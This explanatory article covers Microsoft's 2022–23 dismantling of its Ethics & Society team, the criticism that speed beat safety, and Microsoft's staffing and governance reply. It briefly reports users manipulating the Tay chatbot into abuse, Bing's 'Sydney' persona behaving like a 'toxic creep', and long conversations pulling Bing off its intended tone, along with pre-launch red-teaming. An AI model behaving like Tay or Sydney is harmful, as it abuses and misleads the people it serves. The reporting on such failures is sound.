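# Microsoft's closure of its Ethics &amp; Society team: the criticism and the company's reply

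## The Ethics &amp; Society team and how Microsoft closed it

Ethics & Society was a Microsoft team that helped designers and engineers apply the company's principles for artificial intelligence (AI) to the products they were building. It had about 30 members at its largest, in 2020. Microsoft moved most of the team to other jobs in the company in October 2022 and eliminated the last seven posts in March 2023, while it was rushing to put the AI models of its partner OpenAI into its search engine and other products. AI ethicists, journalists and former members of the team took the closure as a sign that Microsoft was putting speed ahead of safety. Microsoft replied that it remained committed to "responsible AI" and was investing more in it. The company uses that term for the rules, reviews, tools and staff meant to keep its AI systems in line with its principles.

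Much of what the public knows about the closure comes from Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, in which Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton broke the story on 13 March 2023. They drew on unnamed current and former employees and a recording of an internal meeting. Microsoft's account agrees with theirs on the main facts. In *Reflecting on our responsible AI program*, a blog post of 1 May 2023, the head of the company's Office of Responsible AI also described transfers followed by a closure, and gave the same final number of staff. The argument since then has been about how to interpret these facts.

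### What the team did

Microsoft took up AI ethics partly because of Tay, a chatbot it released on Twitter in 2016 that users soon manipulated into posting abuse. According to the World Economic Forum's *4 lessons on designing responsible, ethical tech* (2021), which summarises a case study of the company, Microsoft apologised and began building ethics into its engineering, and by 2018 it had a set of AI principles. The six principles are fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusion, transparency, and accountability.

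Product teams still have to do most of the work of applying principles this general. To make a speech recogniser fair, for example, its designer has to decide whose voices to test. Ethics & Society existed to help with that work. Mira Lane, who led it, described its origins in a 2019 podcast interview, TWIML AI's *Human-Centered Design with Mira Lane*. Microsoft had offered her a job managing designers in a group that turned AI research into products, and she accepted on condition that the work include ethics. Her staff came to include user researchers, designers, engineers, psychologists and ethicists.

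The team's best-known product was a card game called Judgment Call. Players begin by choosing a product, real or invented, and listing the people it affects, including those who never use it and those it shuts out. In each round, according to Everyday Ethics' *Judgment Call The Game*, players draw three cards, which give a rating, a stakeholder and one of Microsoft's principles. They then write a review of the product as that stakeholder would write it. In Lane's example, the product is a car's voice-recognition system, the stakeholder is a woman driver and the rating is one star. The player has to work out what went wrong for her, and writes that she had to yell and the system still did not recognise her. Lane said most such systems were not tuned for a diverse range of voices. The team could then record the fault and look for a fix while the product was still in development.

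An engineer may not want to tell colleagues that their product will fail some of its users, but the game's card makes saying so part of the rules. *Judgment Call the Game* (Ballard, Chappell and Kennedy, 2019) presented the method to other researchers as a mixture of value sensitive design, which builds the values of affected people into a technology from the start, and design fiction, which uses made-up scenarios to explore what a technology might do. In Microsoft's *Responsible innovation*, an article introducing the team's public toolkit, the team's leader warned that the game was no replacement for proper user research, since players only imagine what other people would say.

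Two more exercises in the toolkit partly addressed that. Harms Modeling borrows from computer security, where engineers routinely list the ways an attacker could get into a system. The product team lists the ways its technology could injure people, deny them important services, infringe their rights or damage democratic institutions, and rates each harm on factors such as severity and likelihood. In Community Jury, people whom the product will affect question the engineers and designers directly, with a neutral moderator, in sessions of at least an hour and a half.

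The team also worked on particular products. Lane described one that Microsoft was developing, a device for meeting rooms that would recognise who was present and transcribe what they said. Her researchers interviewed people about it and found, as earlier research had led them to expect, that a recording device changes how people behave in a meeting, and that it changes the behaviour of women, minorities and junior staff more than that of others. They took this back to the product team, argued for an opt-in design that put privacy first, and drew up several alternatives while the engineers carried on building.

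Product teams could turn down this advice. Lane said her group asked those who disagreed to come back with evidence, and she suspected that some teams did not always enjoy having her group around. She also said she heard little objection based on profit, and that people mostly wanted to know how to do the work at scale. Microsoft sponsored the podcast series, so the interview is better evidence of what the team was trying to do than of how often product teams followed its advice.

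### The other responsible AI bodies

Three other groups at Microsoft had responsible AI as their job, and all three outlasted Ethics & Society.

The oldest is the Aether Committee, which advises senior leaders on AI ethics and related research questions. Eric Horvitz, then a research director at the company, founded it in 2016 with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. According to the *Aether Committee* page on Horvitz's website, the committee also ran the reviews of "sensitive uses" until 2019, when it helped to set up the Office of Responsible AI and handed the reviews over. Sensitive uses are AI applications that could seriously injure someone, affect a person's legal position or life chances, or restrict human rights.

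The Office of Responsible AI writes the company-wide rules, above all the Responsible AI Standard, which sets out what teams must do when they build an AI system. It also has some power to stop projects. Microsoft (2021) reported in *The building blocks of Microsoft's responsible AI program* that it had processed more than 200 sensitive-use reviews since July 2019 and had declined some business as a result. In one case, which predates the office, Microsoft turned down a Californian police department that wanted real-time facial recognition on body-worn and dashboard cameras.

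The third group, Responsible AI Strategy in Engineering (RAISE), supplies engineers with the software and systems they need to follow the rules.

Lane's voice-recognition example shows how these jobs differ. The Aether Committee might advise the company's leaders on what fairness requires of speech technology in general. The Office of Responsible AI would write the requirement that binds the car team, and would review the product if it was a sensitive use. RAISE would provide tools for checking whether the system met the requirement. Ethics & Society would work with the system's designers, help them notice the driver who has to shout, and sketch some alternatives. A former member told Platformer that product staff would read the Office of Responsible AI's principles and say, "I don't know how this applies". The team's job was to show them, and to create rules where none existed.

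Other groups at Microsoft also gave practical help, so their roles overlapped with that of Ethics & Society. Responsible AI Champs, a network of employees in engineering and sales teams, helped their colleagues spot ethical problems, and the Office of Responsible AI had helped develop a workshop of its own on assessing a product's impact. Ethics & Society differed in that it was a central team of specialists who served many product teams and did design and research work themselves.

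The team also had a weaker place in the official structure. When Microsoft described its "hub" for responsible AI in January 2021, it listed the Aether Committee, the Office of Responsible AI and RAISE, and the World Economic Forum's summary lists the same three. Neither list includes Ethics & Society, which had been at its largest the year before. *Microsoft Cuts Ethics Squad*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, places the team in the Cognition group, an engineering division that researches and builds AI services. Microsoft could therefore close the team without changing the structure it had described publicly.

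Lane had thought the company needed people working on ethics both at the corporate level and in engineering. She said in 2019 that a corporate body with nobody in engineering to test its ideas could end up producing "PR speak", and that engineering teams left to themselves would drift away from the company's principles. Her group reported problems to the Aether Committee and brought principles back to the engineering teams.

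### October 2022: most of the team moves

In October 2022 a reorganisation cut Ethics & Society to about seven people. Most of the others moved to different parts of Microsoft. The company later said it had placed former members in user research and design teams, and that in 2022 it had put new money into the team behind its Azure OpenAI Service, which lets business customers use OpenAI's models.

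Most of the people who left the team as it shrank from 30 to seven kept a job at Microsoft, so the drop does not show how many were dismissed. It also does not show how many were transferred in October, because the figure of 30 dates from 2020 and neither Platformer nor Microsoft gave the team's size just before the reorganisation.

John Montgomery, Microsoft's corporate vice president of AI, explained the change to the team in a meeting, and Platformer obtained the audio. He said the pressure from chief technology officer Kevin Scott and chief executive Satya Nadella was "very very high" to get OpenAI's newest models, and the ones that would follow, to customers very quickly. He said much of the team would move elsewhere because of that pressure.

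One employee asked Montgomery to reconsider, saying that the team had always been concerned with Microsoft's effect on society and that the company had done significant harm. "Can I reconsider? I don't think I will," Montgomery replied. He said that the pressures had not changed and that he could see things the team could not.

When other staff asked whether this was the end of the team, Montgomery said, "It's not that it's going away — it's that it's evolving." More of the effort would go into the individual product teams, which would take over some of the work of the "central hub". In other words, Microsoft was replacing a central team with embedded staff, ethics specialists who work inside a product team and answer to its managers.

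In this recording, Montgomery was explaining the October transfers, not the closure, which came about five months later and which he had just told the team would not happen. Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, kept the two events separate by dating the remarks to late 2022, but other writers conflated them. Mackie (2023), in *AI Ethics Team Gutted at Microsoft*, wrote that Microsoft eliminated the team largely because of pressure from Nadella and Scott, and credited Montgomery with that explanation. Mackie may well be right about the cause, since the same executive delivered both pieces of news and the rush to ship had not let up. But the audio is direct evidence only about the October transfers, so applying the explanation to the March closure is an inference.

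If Platformer's interval of five months before the closure is roughly right, Microsoft's leaders were already pressing for speed in early October 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November, and its success then set off the public race among technology companies.

### March 2023: the last seven posts

The remaining members said the team was now too small to carry out its plans easily. They had been working on the risks of putting OpenAI's technology into Microsoft's products, and the team had already written a memo about those risks in Bing Image Creator. On 6 March 2023 they were told to join a Microsoft Teams video call at 11:30 a.m. Pacific time for a "business critical update" from Montgomery. On the call they learned that Microsoft was eliminating the team after all.

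A week later, Platformer reported in its opening sentence that Microsoft had laid off the "entire" team. This was accurate, but only seven people remained on the team. A reader who stopped there could easily think that 30 people had lost their jobs.

The closure was part of a much larger round of cuts. Nadella (2023) had announced in a memo to employees on 18 January, *Focusing on our short- and long-term opportunity*, that Microsoft would cut 10,000 jobs, a little under 5 percent of its workforce, while still hiring in "key strategic areas". He also described advances in AI as the start of the next major wave of computing.

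That announcement is probably why some outlets put the closure in January. Hein's *Microsoft Cuts AI Ethics and Society Team as Part of Layoffs* and Harrison Dupré's *Microsoft Laid Off Its Entire AI “Ethics and Society” Division* both gave that month while citing Platformer, whose article has the March date further down. Information Age's *AI ethics staff layoffs across big tech bring safety concerns*, relaying the Financial Times, also gave January. Platformer had tied the closure to the 10,000 cuts, which reporters knew as the January layoffs. But Nadella's memo said that only some of the people affected would hear that day, and SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft announces plan to lay off 10,000 employees, 5% of workforce* (2023) noted at the time that the cuts were to run until 31 March. The team lost its posts on 6 March, nearly seven weeks after the programme was announced but before it was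 due to end.

Those weeks were busy for Microsoft's AI business. On 23 January OpenAI (2023) announced a new multi-year, multibillion-dollar investment from Microsoft, which brought the total to $11 billion by Platformer's count. On 7 February Microsoft (2023) launched a preview of a new version of its search engine, Bing, with an OpenAI-powered chatbot. Google dominated search, and Microsoft told investors that each percentage point of market share it gained would be worth $2 billion a year in revenue. According to Microsoft, Bing had 100 million daily users by early March.

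OpenAI released GPT-4, its most capable language model at that point, on 14 March, the day after the Platformer report. Virtualization Review's *GPT-4, Powering New Bing, 'Surpasses ChatGPT in Its Advanced Reasoning Capabilities'* (2023) reported that Microsoft then confirmed the new Bing had been running on an early version of GPT-4 for the previous five weeks. The public was therefore already using an early version of GPT-4 when Montgomery told the last seven members of Ethics & Society that their jobs had been eliminated.

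## The critics' case that Microsoft put speed ahead of safety

The most specific criticism came from current and former Microsoft employees. They told Platformer that the closure left the company with no dedicated team to tie its AI principles closely to product design, just as it was leading the effort to bring AI tools to the general public. Academics and journalists criticized the timing of the cut and the motives behind it, though most of them were judging from outside the company and some were talking about the whole technology industry.

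### What the product teams lost

Microsoft still had its principles and its Office of Responsible AI, but employees said it had lost the team that helped designers apply those principles to products. On this view, Microsoft could go on publishing sound principles while its designers shipped products that did not reflect them.

One employee said the closure left a basic gap in the user experience and overall design of AI products. "The worst thing", the employee said, was that Microsoft had "exposed the business to risk and human beings to risk". The employee did not tie this prediction to any particular product or injury. In Popular Science's *Microsoft lays off entire AI ethics team*, Duri Long, a Northwestern University researcher who studies how people interact with AI, called dedicated ethics teams vital to developing any technology responsibly, especially AI.

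The employees' argument holds only if embedded staff do this work less well than a central team. That is plausible, because a central team can apply what it learns on one product to the next, and an embedded specialist who wants to delay a launch has to persuade the manager responsible for it. But Platformer published its report a week after the closure, too early to know how the new arrangement would work.

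### Why the timing troubled critics

Long worried mainly about the timing. She wrote that Microsoft was putting OpenAI's technology into Bing and other services while people were still learning what it would mean for society. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, called the decision to close the team "short-sighted".

Others made similar criticisms of the industry as a whole. Andrew Strait, associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had earlier worked on ethics and policy at Google's sister company DeepMind. He told the Financial Times, according to Information Age, that it was "shocking" how many responsible AI staff were losing their jobs when companies arguably needed such teams "more than ever". In *‘It’s an especially bad time’*, a CNN story about cuts at several companies, Duffy reported that Jevin West, an information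 scientist at the University of Washington, compared the moment to the early days of social media. West thought the world would probably be a little better off if companies had had ethics and safety teams then.

The new Bing seemed to confirm the critics' case. Gizmodo recalled that Microsoft's first demonstrations of the chatbot contained financial mistakes and bad advice, and that the company had to suppress an unsettling alter ego called Sydney. Meyer wrote that the chatbot's safeguards had failed to stop it behaving "like a toxic creep".

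These failures are good evidence that Microsoft needed people to look for risks before a launch. They don't show the effects of the closure, because they happened in February, when Ethics & Society still had seven members. Neither Gizmodo nor Meyer reported whether the team had reviewed the chatbot. Either its advice did not prevent the failures, or Microsoft was already launching major AI products without its review.

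### The argument from incentives

A harsher version of the criticism is that Microsoft closed the team because it obstructed product development. Montgomery's recorded remarks about pressure from above are the best evidence for this, though he was explaining the earlier transfers rather than the closure. Members of the team told Platformer that they generally tried to support product development, but that Microsoft's leaders lost interest in the long-term thinking the team specialised in as the company concentrated on shipping AI tools faster than its rivals.

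Schiffer and Newton offered a more general explanation. An ethics team that does its job well can cause delays and legal trouble for its employer. Its staff sometimes have to say "no" or "slow down" to colleagues who do not want to hear it, and a company that is sued may have to hand over the documents in which they record risks. Paul Roetzer, who runs the Marketing AI Institute, told Hein that leaders appeared to see ethical AI teams as "more of a hindrance than a help" while competition was so intense. West likewise suspected that companies competing so closely did not want teams slowing them down.

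Josh Simons, a former AI ethics researcher at Facebook, told the Financial Times that responsible AI teams were among the few groups inside technology companies that made engineers think about the people their systems affect. Abolishing them, he said, left algorithms "at the mercy of advertising imperatives". Simons was describing the industry. His point applies to Bing, where Microsoft expected a larger market share to bring in advertising revenue, but less to the AI services that Microsoft sells to businesses.

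Timnit Gebru, the best-known example of an ethics researcher in conflict with her employer, left Google in 2020. Platformer reported that the company fired her after she published a paper critical of large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. In May 2023 she compared the AI boom to a gold rush in which the people making the money are not the ones in the midst of it (Pringle, 2023, *Ousted Google ethics executive sees A.I. as a ‘gold rush’*). She was talking about incentives across the industry, so her remark is a reason to distrust AI companies in general but is not evidence of why Microsoft closed this team.

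Some explanations depend less on the race. Meyer found it easy to read the closure as "the removal of bothersome friction", but also pointed out that large technology companies were all laying people off, and that jobs they could call redundant were an obvious target. Katie Harbath, a former public policy director at Facebook, suggested to Duffy that chief executives had stopped seeing a return on trust and safety teams because the public kept criticising their companies anyway.

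The job cuts and the hurry to launch products could both explain the closure. A company that has to cut 10,000 jobs will start with the ones it values least, and a company in a hurry to launch products may place less value on people who ask it to wait. The critics need evidence that speed affected the choice of these seven posts, but they don't need to show that Microsoft's leaders set out to silence anyone. Their evidence is the recording from October and the staff's impressions.

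### The Bing Image Creator memo

Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E system to make pictures from written descriptions, is the clearest example of Microsoft not following the Ethics & Society team's advice. Microsoft launched the tool in a handful of countries in October 2022. Earlier that year, the team had described its risks in a memo, parts of which Platformer published.

The memo described a test in which a prompt containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, produced images that were "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". Anyone could therefore get a picture in an artist's style without paying the artist, which the team warned could threaten artists' livelihoods.

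The team said that probably few artists had agreed to let AI developers train systems on their work, and that many probably did not know such systems could produce variations on it in seconds. OpenAI had also changed its terms in 2022 to give users full ownership of the images they made with DALL-E. The team thought it "ethically suspect" to tell users this if an image replicated somebody else's work.

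Much of the memo's case was commercial. Team members warned that complaints from artists and bad publicity would damage Microsoft's brand, and asked the company to deal with the problem before that happened. This fits their account of themselves as people who tried to help products succeed.

They also proposed remedies, including these two:

- Microsoft could block prompts that contained the names of living artists. This would have stopped the kind of prompt used in the test, though probably not one that described an artist's style without giving the name.
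- Microsoft could set up a marketplace, so that someone who searched for an artist's name would see that artist's own work for sale. Some of the demand for the style might then have earned the artist money.

Employees told Platformer that Microsoft adopted neither remedy and launched the tool anyway. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address concerns in the memo, and that the memo had led to further work by its responsible AI team. Both accounts could be true, since the employees meant two particular remedies and Microsoft may have made other changes. Platformer's summary of the reply does not describe the modifications. The evidence supports little more than Gizmodo's description, that Microsoft had "partially ignored" the memo.

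Microsoft did at some point offer a weaker form of the first remedy. PC Gamer's *Bing's AI image generator allows artists to 'limit' its access* quoted the tool's FAQ, where Microsoft said it would let living artists report their names "for limiting the creation of images" associated with them. The team had proposed a block that would protect every living artist from the start. Microsoft's version only limited the images, and only for artists who asked. It could do little for the many artists who, as the memo had warned, did not know what the technology could do.

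Platformer judged that the team had correctly predicted the threat to artists. It cited a lawsuit that Getty Images filed in February 2023 against Stability AI, the maker of a rival image generator, accusing it of improperly using more than 12 million Getty images for training. The lawsuit supports the team's worry about consent and shows that the legal risk was real, though it is not evidence that any artist lost a sale because of Bing Image Creator.

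The memo also complicates the critics' case, because it shows that Microsoft turned down these two remedies while it still had an ethics team to propose them. Microsoft launched the tool in the same month that it moved most of the team, five months before it closed what was left. Gizmodo concluded that executives might not have been listening to the team very much anyway. The episode supports the charge that Microsoft was in a hurry, but it is weaker evidence that the closure removed a safeguard that had been working.

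### How one report became many

Most of the coverage in March 2023 retold a single Platformer article. The technology site The Verge also ran the article, which added to the confusion over who had reported it. Popular Science credited The Verge with breaking the story, and Duffy wrote that former employees had spoken to The Verge. Gizmodo reported that the staff had heard the news in a Zoom meeting, an error that Platformer had also made and later corrected.

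Popular Science, Gizmodo, Meyer and Hein added comments from outsiders, including Long and Roetzer, but did not quote any insiders of their own. Meyer also obtained a new statement from Microsoft and an assessment from the ethicist Joanna Bryson.

Other outlets mainly added opinion. Despite its headline, Windows Central's *Backlash erupts as Microsoft cuts AI ethics staff* quoted no outside critic of the cut. The criticism came from its writer, Samuel Tolbert, who said that none of the artists he followed were happy with the direction of the technology, and that dropping the "already-wilting" team did "not inspire confidence". UC Today's *Microsoft Axed AI Ethics Team* (2023) described the conflict as "AI Safeguards v First to Market" and discussed the closure alongside Microsoft's announcement that week of Copilot, an AI assistant for its office software.

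TechRadar's *Microsofts latest layoffs could be the beginning of the end* made the charge most bluntly, saying the company seemed to be "prioritizing speed over safety". The article also displayed a line about Microsoft's focus on shipping AI tools faster than its rivals, and attributed it to employees "in their open memo". The line was actually Platformer's wording, and the memo was an internal document about the image generator, not an open one. Readers could easily have believed that Microsoft's staff had publicly accused the company of rushing.

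*Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023), a Fortune article, contains a similar exaggeration. According to Bove, executives had told the team that calls to slow down for the sake of ethics "were not appreciated". In the passages that Platformer published, Montgomery refuses to reconsider the transfers but says nothing of that kind. The number of articles is therefore a poor guide to the strength of the case, which still rests on Platformer's unnamed employee sources, its recording and the memo.

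### Cuts at other companies

Bove's article followed a 29 March 2023 Financial Times survey of cuts to responsible AI across the industry. Critics often treated Microsoft's decision as part of this pattern. Bloomberg Law's *Twitch Cuts in Safety, AI Ethics Raise Concerns Among Ex-Workers* (2023) added details about the cuts at Twitch, Amazon's livestreaming service.

| Company | What it cut | Its response |
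|---|---|---|
| Meta | Its Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen engineers and ethics researchers, in September 2022 | Told Bove that most members were still at the company and now worked with product teams |
| Twitter | Its ethical AI team, within a week of Elon Musk becoming chief executive in autumn 2022 | None; it no longer had an active press office |
| Google | An unspecified number of responsible AI jobs | Called the report inaccurate and said it was still investing in these teams |
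| Twitch | Its AI ethics team, in March 2023, and about 15 percent of the staff who monitored abuse, according to former employees quoted by Bloomberg Law | Declined to comment to Duffy beyond its blog post on the layoffs |

The pattern is good evidence that ethics teams were easy to cut, but weaker evidence that companies cut them because of the race to ship generative AI. Meta and Twitter made their cuts before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Musk was cutting all kinds of staff at Twitter, including people who worked on security and human rights. Information Age, citing the Financial Times, put the number of ethics jobs lost only in the dozens, out of tens of thousands of technology workers laid off, though the teams had been small to begin with.

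Meta's case is the closest to Microsoft's, because Meta also broke up a separate team and said that most of its members had gone to work with product teams. Both companies could say they had kept most of the people, even though the teams no longer existed.

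## What Microsoft said in reply, March to May 2023

Microsoft did not deny that it had closed Ethics & Society. It replied to critics that responsible AI work was growing elsewhere in the company. It made this case several times between 13 March and 1 May, at first with general assurances and finally with a headcount and an argument about how to organise the work.

### Two statements in two days

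Microsoft first replied in the Platformer report, saying that over the previous six years it had increased the number of people in its product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI who, "along with all of us at Microsoft", were accountable for putting its principles into practice. It also thanked Ethics & Society for its "trailblazing work".

By the next afternoon the company was giving reporters a different statement. Meyer printed it in Fortune, and at almost the same time Gizmodo added it to *Microsoft Scraps Entire Ethical AI Team Amid AI Boom* in an update. UC Today was still using a close variant on 17 March.

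| Subject | Statement of 13 March | Statement of 14 March |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics & Society | Thanks for its "trailblazing work" | No mention |
| Product teams | More people "accountable" for applying the principles | More people "dedicated" to making sure the company follows them |
| Office of Responsible AI | More people | Greater "scale and scope", with examples of what it does |
| Reorganisation | No mention in the published text | Growing investment had sometimes meant "adjusting team structures to be more effective" |

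Neither text says outright that Microsoft had closed the team. The first implies it by thanking the team for work it "did", which Gizmodo called an inadvertent confirmation. Someone who read only the second would learn that Microsoft had rearranged some teams, but not that it had closed one.

The comparison is limited because Platformer replaced part of the first statement with an ellipsis. The point about investment was not new on 14 March, since Platformer had already paraphrased Microsoft's claim that overall investment in this work was rising despite the layoffs. Other parts of the second text may have been in the missing passage.

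Gizmodo also said that Microsoft had first placed the extra staff in the Office of Responsible AI and later described them more generally. But Gizmodo had dropped an "and" when it copied the first statement, which named both the product teams and the office. The change from "accountable" to "dedicated" matters more. An engineer can be accountable for following a principle and spend very little time on it, whereas "dedicated" suggests a specialist. Microsoft gave no figures at this stage to show which description was more accurate.

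In both statements, Microsoft also measured growth over six years, starting in about 2017, before the Office of Responsible AI existed. Staff numbers could have risen over that period and still fallen in the year before the statements, which the critics were complaining about.

### "Hundreds of people"

At the end of March, when newspapers were reporting cuts to ethics teams across the industry, Microsoft began to mention Ethics & Society again. It told Bove and Duffy that the team had played a "key role" in its responsible AI work. It also told Bove that it had worked since 2017 to "institutionalize" this work by building it into the company's engineering systems and processes.

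Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw told the Washington Post that fewer than 10 people had lost their jobs and that some former members now worked in the company's other responsible AI groups. Nelson (2023), in *Tech Firms are Laying Off Their AI Ethicists (Sigh)*, dates the Post article to 30 March. Shaw's figure was a fair correction for readers who thought Microsoft had dismissed a large department, though it covered only the final closure, not the team's earlier shrinking.

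Shaw added, "We have hundreds of people working on these issues across the company." Microsoft gave Duffy almost the same sentence and added that the hundreds included "net new, dedicated responsible AI teams". The company was describing what it had built since 2017, so the Office of Responsible AI, founded in 2019, would count as one of the new teams. The phrase doesn't necessarily mean that Microsoft had set up replacements for Ethics & Society.

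The Financial Times article, available as Creatori di Futuro's *Big tech companies cut AI ethics staff, raising safety concerns*, reported that the hundreds of people worked in the Office of Responsible AI, whereas Bove described them as working across the company, including in that office.

This matters because the two versions describe very different safeguards. If the several hundred people worked in one office, they would be a large group of specialists with their own managers, outside the teams trying to ship products, and losing seven people elsewhere would hardly weaken them. If they were spread across the company, they could include engineers and sales staff who deal with responsible AI alongside other work and answer to product teams' managers. The protection they offer would then depend on how much time they have for that work and whether their managers listen to them.

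The Financial Times probably shortened what it was told, since it was paraphrasing, and Shaw and the statement to Duffy both included the words "across the company". Microsoft's next set of figures made the newspaper's version very hard to believe.

### Crampton's post of 1 May

Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer and head of its Office of Responsible AI, gave the fullest reply in a post on Microsoft's blog. She wrote that people at a recent summit on generative AI had kept asking her how the company did responsible AI and how well placed it was "to meet this moment", and she did not present the post as an answer to critics. She mentioned the closure near the end, in a passage on investing in people.

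Crampton wrote that "nearly 350 people" worked on responsible AI at Microsoft, 129 of them full time. For the other roughly 220, it was a core part of a job that included other duties. Because 129 was the full-time total for the whole company, the Office of Responsible AI could not have employed hundreds of full-time specialists.

She did not say how much time the 221 spent on the work. If they gave it half their time, Microsoft had the equivalent of about 240 full-time staff, or about 173 if they gave it a fifth.

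The seven people who lost their jobs in March equaled about 5 percent of Microsoft's total of full-time specialists, which supports the company's view that the closure was a small change. A team of 30, the size of Ethics & Society in 2020, would have equaled nearly a quarter of that total. Crampton said the total had grown since 2017 but gave no earlier figure, so readers cannot tell from her post whether Microsoft had more or fewer full-time specialists than a year before.

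Her account of the closure was much more direct than the March statements. She wrote that Microsoft had moved members of Ethics & Society into user research and design teams, then made "the hard decision to wind down the remainder", which affected seven people.

Crampton also counted "critical new investments" in the Azure OpenAI team as a change to Microsoft's "responsible AI ecosystem". This is hard to assess because that team runs a commercial product, and she did not say how much of the money went to looking for risks rather than to building and selling the service.

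She also gave a different reason for the reorganisation. Montgomery had attributed the October transfers to pressure for speed, while Crampton said Microsoft had learned from experience which structures worked best. Her post did not address the pressure or mention the 10,000 job cuts. Both reasons could be true, since a company can move specialists into product teams because it is in a hurry and also because it thinks they will be more useful there.

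Finally, she promised that Microsoft would hire more people, assign more of its existing staff to responsible AI full time and train others. She gave no number, and Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Said To Be Hiring for Responsible AI Efforts* (2023) noted that she gave no timing either. She promised only to report progress "in the coming months".

Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), a policy paper published on 25 May, made the promise slightly firmer, saying the company was investing in its next fiscal year to expand the work. It also committed Microsoft to an annual public report on how it manages AI. In the foreword, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described the staff as "almost 350 employees specializing" in the field. That description was generous, since a later chapter makes clear that nearly two-thirds of them had other duties.

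Smith also wrote that reviews of sensitive uses had sped up "to match the pace of AI advances". Microsoft's own totals only partly support this. It had processed more than 200 reviews by January 2021 and more than 600 by May 2023, almost 150 of them in the last 11 months. The final rate was roughly 14 a month, up from about 11 before 2021 but no higher than in the year and a half in between. The totals are rounded and could hide small changes, but they show no surge in reviews while Microsoft was hurrying to release OpenAI's models.

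### The case for embedded staff

Crampton argued that "a single team or a single discipline" could not have met Microsoft's aims. The company had more than 200,000 employees and was adding AI to its search engine, office software and cloud services at the same time. Even with 30 members, Ethics & Society could work closely with only a few products at a time. A specialist who belongs to a product team can follow one product from the first sketch and hear about a bad design decision before anyone acts on it.

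Crampton's justification drew on a model that Microsoft had described two years before the closure. In January 2021, the company said it had borrowed this "hub-and-spoke" model from its work on privacy, security and accessibility. The hub consists of the central groups, and the spokes, including the "champions" in individual teams, apply the rules and answer for the results. By 2023 each core business group also had senior leaders in charge of responsible AI.

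The model also addresses the former employee's complaint that product staff could not see how the principles applied to them. Microsoft had met this problem when it tested the first version of its Responsible AI Standard with 10 engineering groups and two customer-facing teams. Some found the rules too open-ended and asked for more concrete requirements. The second version, published in 2022, is more specific, so designers should need less help interpreting it. It breaks each principle into goals, sets out the steps a team must take to reach them and points to tools that can help.

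Written rules can also spread lessons from one product to others, which is one of the main advantages of a central team. *Governing AI* gives the example of speech-to-text software. An academic study had found that the technology made nearly twice as many errors for some Black speakers as for white ones. Microsoft consulted a sociolinguist, collected more varied recordings to narrow the gap in its own products, and then added what it had learned to the Standard. Every team building an AI system has to follow the Standard, whereas Ethics & Society could pass on such a lesson only to the teams it had time to advise.

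The paper presents the new Bing as an example of this system. Microsoft says it began testing GPT-4 in the late summer of 2022 by trying to make the model produce harmful answers, and that a mixed team of experts later did the same with Bing. Engineers then built automated measurements of the harms and filters to reduce them. Microsoft credits groups including the Office of Responsible AI, the Aether Committee, Microsoft Research and its engineers, but does not name Ethics & Society, though the list may not be complete.

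People at Microsoft looked for risks before the launch but did not prevent all of them. Microsoft says it learned during the public preview that very long conversations could push the chatbot away from its intended tone, so it limited their length.

Microsoft's argument is weakest where it moves from needing more than a single team to closing this one. Before the reorganisation, the company already had champions and other central groups alongside Ethics & Society, so it was not relying on a single team. The hub-and-spoke model also requires a strong hub, and a Microsoft training page describes the model as combining centralised and decentralised approaches. To justify the closure, Crampton needed to show that the specialists did more good inside product teams, or that the remaining central groups could take over the work of the team's last seven members. She cited Microsoft's experience but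 gave no examples.

The comparison with privacy is also imperfect. A privacy specialist who wants to delay a launch in Europe can cite the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. In 2023 responsible AI champions could rarely cite a law written for AI, so they depended more on the company's own rules and on managers willing to enforce them.

### The Responsible AI Council

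Microsoft's answer to that last problem was the Responsible AI Council, a senior group that oversees the work across the company. Crampton listed it first in her post, under committed leadership. Brad Smith and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, co-chair it, and she wrote that chief executive Satya Nadella had supported its creation. The council meets regularly and brings the Aether Committee, the Office of Responsible AI and other specialists together with the business leaders who have to carry out the policy. *Governing AI* adds that a committee of Microsoft's board oversees the whole programme.

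In principle, this lets embedded staff bypass a reluctant manager, since a dispute could reach people with the authority to delay a product. Crampton called the meetings "challenging and refreshing" and said they dealt with difficult questions, but she did not describe any decision the council had made or say whether it had ever delayed a launch.

Its membership can also support either side. Scott was one of the two executives Montgomery had named as the source of the pressure to move quickly. As co-chair he was well placed to slow a product down, but the specialists would first have to persuade someone who was also pushing for its release.

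## How observers judged the reply, and what the evidence shows

After Crampton's post, nobody disputed that Microsoft had closed Ethics & Society, but people still disagreed about why it had done so, whether its staff figures addressed the criticism, and whether specialists spread among product teams could do the work of a central team.

### Was speed the reason?

Montgomery's recorded remarks about pressure from above explain the transfers of October 2022, but the March closure also fits the company-wide job cuts. The New York Times published further evidence in April 2023, in an article available from Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Its reporters drew on internal documents and accounts from 15 current and former employees of Microsoft and Google.

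Around May 2022, ethicists and other employees at Microsoft reportedly warned in writing that a planned chatbot's technology could flood Facebook groups with disinformation, weaken people's critical thinking and erode the shared facts a modern society depends on. Microsoft launched the new Bing the following February. Releasing a product after such a warning can be reasonable, and Microsoft said it had limited the first release. It also said it had built filters against hate speech and other obviously harmful content, but such filters do little to protect people's critical thinking.

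Five current and former employees also told the Times that Microsoft did not consistently enforce or follow the guidelines of its own Office of Responsible AI. Transparency is one of the company's six principles, yet three people involved in the chatbot said Microsoft's ethics experts could not get answers about the data OpenAI had used to develop its systems. Crampton replied that experts from across Microsoft had worked on Bing and that key people had access to the training data. Both accounts could be true if the ethics experts were not among those key people, but that would do little to defend Microsoft against the criticism.

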